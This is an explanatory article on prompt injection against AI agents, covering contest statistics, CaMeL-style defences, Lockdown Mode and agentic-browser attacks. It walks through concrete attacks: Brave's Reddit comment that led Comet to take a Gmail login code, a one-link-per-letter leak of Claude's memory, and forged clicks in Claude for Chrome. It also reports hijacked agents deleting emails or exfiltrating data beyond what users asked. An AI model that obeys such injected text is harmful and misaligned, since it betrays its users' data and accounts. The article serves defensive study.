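In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval started a contest at hackmyclaw.com, where he published an AI agent's email address and challenged people to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people had taken part by June, and 6,000 attempts failed. Ordinary readers may find this more persuasive than any system card. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using Opus 4.6 and only about fifteen lines of security instructions. The contest cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended the agent's account because it received so many emails. Willison found the result surprising but said it matched what he had been seeing himself.

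The arithmetic behind Willison's "failing grade", which gives a 1% attack a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, also helps to show how much this proves. It works backwards too, from a run of failures to a limit on the success rate *p*. We look for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

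The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. For 6,000 failures it is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If the true rate were higher than that, a contest of this size would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. For the 129 browser scenarios in which attacks on Opus 5 failed, the limit is 2.3% of such scenarios, so the true rate could be well above the headline figure of 0%.

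The 0.05% limit assumes that the attempts were independent, but they weren't. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) covers the first three days and 4,000 emails. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent that has just read hundreds of crude attacks may be more alert to a good one than an ordinary user's agent, which might meet the good one first. One person also sent twenty variations in four minutes, which hardly count as twenty separate tests. If we count the 2,000 people instead of their emails, the limit rises to 0.15%.

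A more serious problem is that *p* is an average over the people who happened to take part. Suppose that one email in 10,000 comes from an expert whose attack works half the time, and that all the others always fail. The average success rate is then 0.005%, and a contest with 6,000 emails would end without a leak 74% of the time. The organiser would then report a perfect score, even though the expert would need only a couple of tries to succeed. More emails from the same crowd would tighten the limit for that crowd, but would do little to help estimate the success rate of an expert who stayed away.

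Results depend on the setting as well as the attackers. Opus 4.6 leaked nothing in 6,000 emails during Irarrázaval's contest, but in Anthropic's own computer-use test a single attempt hijacked it 17.8% of the time. That test used different attacks and a different task, without a stream of clumsy attempts to alert the model. The agent in the contest rarely replied, so most attempts were single emails with no follow-up. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent twenty variations at once. He also suspected that a weaker model would have leaked the secret.

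### Harder to hijack, but with no guarantee

The evidence suggests that the best models have become much harder to hijack since 2025. Crude injections now mostly fail, and attackers need more attempts, better tools or unusual skill. This matters to ordinary users, because someone who sends the same hostile text to a million inboxes can't adapt it to each one. For that kind of attack, the average success rate is roughly the right measure, and it has fallen a long way.

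That number does not measure the risk to a company with a secret worth weeks of an expert's time. The expert can choose the weakest model and the most promising task, practise in private and send the email only when it works. These tests put no limit on how often such a person would succeed, and the record of the twelve defences gives reason to expect that they sometimes would. The jump from 2.5% to 14.8% on GPT-5.6 Luna came from one new idea. Nasr and colleagues point out that no such experiment can prove a defence robust, because the best possible result is that people try as hard as they can to break it and fail.

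The researchers did not test defences in which the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text. An injected instruction can't add a step to such an agent's plan, so in most of the scenarios they had chosen, the attacks would have been certain to fail however they were worded. But these defences suit only a limited set of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next.

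## CaMeL and Lockdown Mode: limits enforced outside the model

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich present CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a system built around an agent that plans before it reads any outside text. They assume that a language model will sometimes be fooled, and they use ordinary software to limit the consequences. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that "doesn't just throw more AI at the problem".

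### One request through CaMeL

In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For this request, the program would look roughly like this:

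```
notes    = find_recent_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. It returns one piece of information at a time, in a set format such as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the privileged model's program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model can use the variable `address` in that program without seeing the address itself.

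Suppose an attacker adds text to the notes that orders the assistant to email all the user's contracts to an outsider. The text may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a document name and an address, and the program has no line that collects contracts. The attack fails however the attacker words it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if the user's instruction and other trusted information determine a plan in advance, and the agent can't leave that plan.

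A cleverer attacker leaves the plan alone and changes Bob's address in the notes. The quarantined model returns the false address, the program runs as intended, and the attacker receives the document. Willison had proposed this two-model design in 2023, which he called "Dual LLM". He learned of the flaw from the CaMeL paper.

CaMeL deals with the false address through capabilities. In Hardy's story of the compiler, a capability was a key to a file. Here it is a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from others, the interpreter works out the new tag from the old ones. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, use a simple version of this. They rank sources from most to least trusted (fixed text in the program, the user's input, outside data, the quarantined model's output) and give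 a new value *z* the least trusted rank among the values $x_i$ that went into it:

$$\text{prov}(z) = \max_i \ \text{prov}(x_i)$$

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the call, its values and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow only recipients the user already trusts. Bob's supposed new address came from the notes and isn't among those recipients, so the interpreter can stop and ask the user. The attacker gets the document only if the user approves that address.

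An attacker can still falsify data in ways that no policy forbids. If Bob asked for this year's price list, an attacker could change the notes to show that he wanted last year's. As long as Bob may read both, every check passes and he gets the wrong one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't change the recipient or trigger a second email, but it can rewrite the message. How much an injection can change depends on which outside data the program uses. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, the program takes only the sender's address from an email, so an injection can't alter the subject or body of the reply.

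The plan may also contain a choice. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking if the hotel writes that its pool is closed. An attacker can then trigger the cancellation with a forged email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the user's request already allowed for both outcomes.

### What the guarantee costs

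Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test on which Nasr and colleagues broke seven other defences. Later teams that reran CaMeL found it less useful than the original paper had. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing defence that keeps the usual loop of tool calls, completed 59 and also had a low attack success rate. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their test, which may explain part of the difference.

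Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, some newer and some older, in October 2026. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

Much of this penalty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before the result exists, whereas an ordinary agent reads the result before deciding what to do. The code fails if it was written for a list and the tool returns a paragraph. The researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool's description before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Stronger models write better programs, so the penalty may keep shrinking. But better programming won't help with a request to do whatever the plumber's email says, because the plan depends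 on an email the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any benefit for it. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. The case for CaMeL depends less on these percentages than on the fact that attackers can't add steps to its program by rewording their attacks.

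These tests used no policies, because the researchers thought any choice would be arbitrary. Without them, the false address in the meeting notes would get through. The 13.4 points therefore exclude the tasks that policies would block and the time people would spend deciding who may read which file and which recipients to trust, and keeping those decisions up to date.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and also worry that users will tire of approving actions and start approving everything. Willison said that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous", since after two decades in the field he still struggled with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He hoped for a version of CaMeL with good default policies and a clear interface.

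Besides defending against attacks, CaMeL could keep a user's mail and files private from the company that supplies the large model. Reading an address out of a document is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer. The company would still see the user's request.

### Six patterns and the privilege rule

CaMeL tries to keep the agent as general as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a group that includes Debenedetti, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead which narrower agents would be safe. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

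| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through the results, though the user's own request may contain hostile text |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
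| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through named variables | Falsify a variable |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database query |

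The narrower designs limit the damage from an attack by restricting what text passes from one step to the next. In the map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file wrongly counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by writing a real one. Deleting the user's request protects against attacks by the user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search for current offers, then writes the quote without seeing the customer's words.

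David C of the NCSC recommends both papers, along with the rule from Willison and Bista that a model should have no more privileges than whoever wrote what it reads. If $P_i$ is the set of things that the *i*-th person whose text the model has read is allowed to do, the model may do only what all of them may do:

$$P_{\text{model}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

David C applies this to email. A company wouldn't give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so it shouldn't give that access to a model reading a random outsider's email. The rule is easy to remember and doesn't require judging whether a text looks suspicious. But applying it to a single model rules out most of what people want from an email assistant, because the assistant could no longer search the mailbox or reply once it had opened a stranger's message.

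CaMeL gets around this by using two models. The privileged model reads only the user's words and keeps the user's privileges, while the quarantined model reads text from third parties and has no privileges. The rule then applies to each model separately, and the policies govern the values that pass between them.

### When one agent instructs another

That arrangement can fail when a company uses several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no policies. A coordinating agent could consult a database agent and a notification agent. The notification agent could send emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

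The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the stranger's planted instruction. The notification agent's privileged model, which acts with the user's privileges, treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data out.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has at least one request that allows it. In their larger test, all the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL worked this way.

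Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate channels for instructing another agent. One carries the instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and the other carries the content and the recipient's name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. The design closely resembles a parameterised SQL query. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and the completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

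Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen. In their example, a security team's agent investigates an alert and may then disconnect a computer from the network, but only with approval. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL may run a long and expensive investigation before it stops at the last line. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take and checks that each one satisfies a condition such as

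$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(\textit{host}) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(\textit{host})\big)$$

If a path fails, the software shows it to the privileged model, which can add the missing step before anything runs. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Both successors require a developer to build the agent around CaMeL. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* points out that existing agents would need their orchestration software rewritten from scratch, and proposes a defence called Argus that attaches to an agent as it is. Argus runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and monitors which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. It blocks operations that don't fit the user's request and lets the agent continue with the rest.

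Across four recent models, Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks and had little effect on ordinary tasks. This is far from a guarantee of safety. Argus has to determine from the user's request which operations belong to the task, and some of those judgements depend on interpreting meaning. Moving a defence outside the model makes it harder for hostile text to disable, but the defence can still fail if the rule it enforces is unreliable.

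### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a setting called Lockdown Mode, since they don't write policies or redesign agents themselves. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, published in February 2026, the company described it as a "deterministic setting" for organisations on its business, education and healthcare plans. Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* reported its arrival on personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

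Lockdown Mode limits the ways data can leave, the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta, but it doesn't separate the user's words from a stranger's. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages when the setting is on, so a request for a web address containing private data shouldn't reach an attacker's server. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't fetch them from the web, which removes the route EchoLeak used in Copilot. Agent mode and deep research are off. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and users can't let code written in its Canvas editor use the network. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. Shopping agents don't work.

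When Lockdown Mode is on in ChatGPT, hostile text can still get in through a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Memory, uploads and conversation sharing work as before. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps whatever network access it had, so the mode does not protect programmers there.

In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps stay connected. OpenAI advises them to let an app make changes only if they are sure that only people they trust will see the result. It is hard to be sure, because even a message sent only to the user can leak files, as PromptArmor showed in its attack on Copilot Cowork.

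OpenAI acknowledges that data may still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so they don't have to give up live browsing everywhere. But injected text could make ChatGPT ask them to turn it off, much as Bing Chat once pressed its user to follow a link.

OpenAI is less clear about who needs Lockdown Mode than about what it restricts. The help page recommends the setting to people and organisations that "handle sensitive data" and want stricter protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "not meant for everyone" but for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they have. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT now has a Lockdown Mode, but should you enable it?* gave journalists and activists as examples and reported that, according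 to OpenAI, the standard protections were enough for everyone else.

Willison liked Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed restrictions rather than on another model that an attacker might fool. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's help page supports him, since the company can't promise that nothing will leak even with Lockdown Mode on, and the default settings leave more routes open for data to leave. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that the model alone won't stop every attack.

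Willison's inference and OpenAI's advice can both be right, because OpenAI is judging how likely a determined attacker is to target an ordinary user, while Willison is describing what might happen if one did. A reader of Digital Trends would learn only about the likelihood. Readers who aren't journalists or activists may still have sensitive data, such as bank statements, and advice based on the data in a particular chat would be more useful to them than advice based on their profession.

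### Permitted addresses that leaked

Fixed rules at other companies have failed through the kind of "unforeseen combinations" OpenAI warned about. In September 2025 Sasi Levi of Noma Security got customer data out of Salesforce's agent through an image. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but it had let the registration of one expire, and the researchers bought it. In January 2026 PromptArmor found that the only domains Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact included Anthropic's own. An attacker could put a key to their own Anthropic account in the hostile text and have the agent upload the user's files to that account.

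Claude's web fetch tool had a different kind of rule, which kept Claude from composing its own addresses but left a visible gap. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's messages or search results. The software would refuse any other address, however persuasive a hostile page was.

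The list of permitted sources also included pages that Claude had already fetched. Willison noticed this when the tool came out in September 2025. He had hoped the software would accept only addresses from the user. Anthropic warned developers of a "residual risk" and suggested that they limit the number of fetches, restrict the domains or, if they were worried about leaks, turn the tool off.

Ayush Paul used this permission against Claude's ordinary chat assistant ten months later. In Paul (2026), *The Memory Heist*, he explains that Claude's memory interested him because people tell assistants about their work, the health of their relationships and other private matters. Claude keeps a short summary of the user that goes into every conversation, and it can search old conversations. An attacker therefore had something to steal even if the user had uploaded nothing.

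Claude spelled out Paul's details by following one link per letter, and the rule allowed every one of them. The rule controlled which addresses Claude could write, but the information was in its choice among them. If each page offers *k* links and Claude follows *n* of them in turn, the attacker can distinguish

$$k^n$$

different messages. With 26 letters and ten steps, that is about 141 trillion, far more than enough to identify a name. The developer version of the tool had no default limit on the number of fetches, so only Claude's patience would have kept the message short.

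Willison (2026) adds in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed its trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Someone checking the link in a normal browser wouldn't have seen it. According to Paul, the conversation also gave no sign of the leak.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and paid him no reward. It fixed the problem by removing Claude's permission to follow links on fetched pages. Claude can no longer browse from page to page as freely, but Paul's method now fails no matter what text the website contains to persuade Claude.

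## AI browsers and the comparison with phishing

Anthropic stopped Paul's attack by removing one permission from Claude's fetch tool. Removing permissions is harder with an agent inside a web browser, because people want it to follow links, fill in forms and use the accounts they are already logged in to. Perplexity, an AI search company, built such an agent into its browser, Comet. OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and Anthropic offers a Chrome extension called Claude in Chrome, originally Claude for Chrome.

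### The separation between websites

A person may have their bank open in one tab and a stranger's website in another. A rule called the same-origin policy has kept such sites apart since 1995. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the rule stops the stranger's site from reading or changing the bank's page, or taking the cookies stored for it. In the University of Washington's announcement of their study, Roesner says that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose someone to an attack, but that people can now safely visit almost any site.

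The policy restricts websites, but a user can still copy an account number from one tab to another, and an agent can do much the same. If instructions on an untrusted page cause the agent to open the user's bank account and copy something out, the untrusted site never accesses the bank's page itself, so the browser detects no violation to block. The separation between sites then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

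### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

Brave, which makes a competing browser, found this weakness in Comet in July 2025 while comparing it with Brave's own assistant. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration that starts with a comment on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, and the agent did the rest:

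1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra full stop after "perplexity.ai". Browsers treat that as a different site, where the user wasn't logged in, so the agent could request a one-time login code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

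The attacker could then read the reply and take over the Perplexity account. Reddit's page never had access to Gmail, but the agent did.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

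Chaikin and Sahib suggest marking web pages as untrusted, checking each proposed action against the user's request, and asking the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email. They also want browsers to keep agents separate from ordinary browsing, and ask why summarising a Reddit discussion should require the ability to open someone's email. Only this separation would have protected Gmail even if the agent had been completely fooled and the user had approved everything. In October, Brave reported similar attacks using screenshots that contained text people can't see. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that this was "a systemic challenge" for all AI browsers.

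Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers and extensions in early 2026. Their malicious page displayed another website inside a frame, the way a news page displays an advertisement. They used an injection to instruct the agent to include the framed site in its summary and type the summary into a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. This worked on Atlas in agent mode. The agents in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Google's Gemini had the access such an attack needs, but the researchers didn't complete an attack on them. Site owners can block this version of the attack by preventing their sites from being displayed in frames.

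The agents in Brave, Firefox and Microsoft's Edge could do less and were safer. Microsoft helped fund the research. The researchers said OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection. In Kohlbrenner's view, "browser agents aren't ready for the public", even for fairly knowledgeable users.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that had read Reddit might then need permission before it used Gmail. But a strict rule would also block much of an agent's useful work, such as carrying dates from an email to an airline's site for a user planning a holiday. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents keep sites apart. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model repeatedly rewrites the text on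 a malicious page to make an agent move data between sites.

### Anthropic's attack rates for Chrome

Anthropic has published more figures for its browser agent than OpenAI has for Atlas. They come from several tests, so they don't form a single falling line:

| Published | Attacks in the test | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
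| November 2025 | Combinations of known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the November 2025 safeguards |
| August 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), which announced a trial with 1,000 users. In one successful attack, Claude deleted a user's emails after a message that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for this for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. New safeguards stopped that attack and, in a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Willison nevertheless called the overall rate of 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, when the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%,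 Anthropic wrote that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test worked on its newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired the test. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on a harder test, with all the current safeguards, attackers failed against Opus 5 and succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5, in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity.

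The two results for Opus 4.5 are a reason to read that zero cautiously. In November 2025 the safeguards seemed to stop most of the attacks that got past the model, but they made almost no difference against the stronger attacks. Although the tests may differ in other ways, we would expect this if the safeguards had mainly learned to recognise the attacks known at the time, as many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done. Anthropic claims only that its present approach defends against "current attacks".

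A user is more likely to see the figure on Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8. That figure comes from a test that combines known techniques. The page also says that new kinds of attack may emerge and that the risk is not zero.

The same figures led Anthropic to rely less on user approval. In the pilot, it described permissions as the first line of defence. Claude in Chrome now approves actions by default when a classifier labels them safe, although users can choose to approve each one themselves.

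### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw that these percentages don't cover. According to The Hacker News (2026), a click on a particular button on Anthropic's website made Claude for Chrome start one of nine set tasks. Three of the tasks involved the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked, so another extension with access to the site could fake the click with six lines of code.

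By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 when approval was required and 9.6 when it wasn't. Anthropic had introduced the fixed list of tasks after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, let other extensions send Claude any prompt. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News inspected the version released on 7 July and found the faulty code still there. There was no patch as of 14 July.

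Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presented this as one of four July findings that involved the same flaw. The security company Adversa AI lists the others as attacks involving ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions. Manifold also classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits badly because the attacker supplies no text. Claude receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote, and the attack works the same way whichever Claude model is running.

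The forged click is closer to Hardy's confused deputy, because the extension uses the user's authority on behalf of another program. Unlike the weakness in Comet, this flaw has a simple fix. Manifold says one extra line of code would reject fake clicks. The extension would still have the flaw even if its model resisted every hostile web page, and a user who read only Anthropic's attack rates wouldn't know about it.

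Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* also gave users unusually effective advice, which was to turn off "Act without asking" and review their other extensions. Turning off the setting restores the approval box, and reviewing extensions may lead users to remove the malicious one. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude in Chrome.

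### How OpenAI explains the risk

OpenAI published its main public explanation of prompt injection in November 2025, about two weeks after it launched Atlas. It describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, meaning an attack that works by deceiving someone. OpenAI compares it to phishing, in which attackers send emails to try to trick people into giving away sensitive information. With prompt injection, they try to trick an AI into doing something its user didn't ask for. OpenAI also compares it to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, another threat that everyone had to learn about. At the time, OpenAI hadn't seen many attackers adopt the technique, but it expected them to put a lot of effort into it. A shorter page on OpenAI's website includes the comparison with phishing but not the one with viruses.

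In a December post, OpenAI described a model it had trained to attack Atlas. This attacker writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the Atlas agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the text several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. Some of the attacks the model found led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder, the agent now notices the email that had made it resign on its user's behalf, and asks the user what to do.

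The post gave no success rate from before or after the update, so readers couldn't tell how much safer Atlas had become. Most of the coverage was about OpenAI's statement in the post that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported both that statement and the objections of outside experts. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users yet. Nolan also wrote that Atlas's Watch Mode makes users confirm sensitive actions, but those confirmations are a separate feature. OpenAI describes Watch Mode as pausing the agent on sensitive sites when the user switches to another tab.

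### The advice to users

OpenAI's November article gives users five pieces of advice. It wrote them for its own products, but Brave's attack on Comet is a good way to see what each could achieve:

| OpenAI's advice | What it could do against an attack like Brave's |
|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access, for example with Atlas's logged-out mode | Keep the agent out of Gmail, so that it can't read the login code |
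| Check each request for confirmation carefully | Nothing in Comet, which asked for none; a browser that asked before posting the reply would give the user a chance to stop it |
| Watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site | Let an attentive user see Gmail open and stop the agent |
| Give specific instructions instead of broad ones | Very little, since "summarise this page" is already specific |
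| Keep up with the latest safety advice | Nothing during the attack, though it may lead the user to a safer setting beforehand |

The first suggestion works even if an attack fools both the agent and the user, but the second and third require the user to notice something wrong. Researchers have separately tested whether users notice. OpenAI compares watching the agent to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. That fairly describes the effort involved, and it means the user can't do much else. The shorter page leaves out the suggestion to watch the agent and includes a caveat that the advice may not prevent every attack.

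Watch Mode, a safeguard in ChatGPT Atlas, didn't always start. mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* quotes Willison's account of testing the browser when it launched. He used Atlas on GitHub and a bank's website, and the agent kept working when he switched to another application.

Anthropic's advice is stricter. It tells users to start with trusted sites, avoid pages with contributions from unknown people, and use a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The second recommendation would rule out Reddit and most shops that publish customer reviews. Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension for finances, legal documents, health information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Yet in its launch announcement, it recommends using Claude in Chrome, with people's existing logins, for companies' internal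 dashboards and vendor portals, some of which surely hold sensitive company data.

### Who has been deceived

Comparing prompt injection to phishing quickly conveys to a layperson that someone is trying to deceive, that the hostile message may look ordinary, and that nobody should expect the problem to disappear. Many more people know about phishing than about SQL injection. The comparison also fits some attacks closely. The "mailbox hygiene" email might have fooled a busy employee, and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. OpenAI concluded that filtering out such attacks is the same problem as detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

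Kohlbrenner says that agents face the attacks used on humans, adapted for machines, but are also open to some that "human users wouldn't fall for". A human assistant who found an order behind a spoiler tag on Reddit wouldn't fetch their employer's login code. A person would also be unlikely to fall for the absurd arguments in Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning.

Shortly after OpenAI's December post, The Decoder objected that by treating prompt injection and phishing as alike, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do. It argued that companies can train people to resist phishing, which exploits human inattention, trust and haste, but that prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the product, which OpenAI has to fix.

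The first half of this argument is oversimplified, because models can be trained too. OpenAI did so in the update The Decoder was reporting on, and every Atlas user received the result. But only the vendor can train the model this way, which supports The Decoder's conclusion. Someone who receives a phishing email can at least see it. In Brave's attack, the user never saw the hostile text and made no decision about it, so a warning about suspicious messages would have been useless.

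OpenAI's own articles give less support to the charge that it shifts responsibility to users. The November article spends more space on what the company does than on what users should do, and the December one is mostly about the company's own attacker. Anthropic is more explicit, telling users on its help page, "You remain responsible for all browser actions", including purchases and messages sent. That is reasonable when Claude buys what the user asked for, but much less so when a stranger has hijacked the agent and the user followed Anthropic's instructions.

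OpenAI's best reply came in the March article, which compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and deals with people who may lie to get them. The company trains its staff but expects some of them to be fooled, so its computer system limits how much each employee can refund and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI says developers should place the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would have. A model that can be deceived can still be useful if its powers are limited in this way.

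One such control in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. In Atlas, Safe Url covers bookmarks and the pages the agent opens. OpenAI doesn't mention comments typed into a website, and Brave's attack used one to send out the login code. Lockdown Mode is a similar but stricter control.

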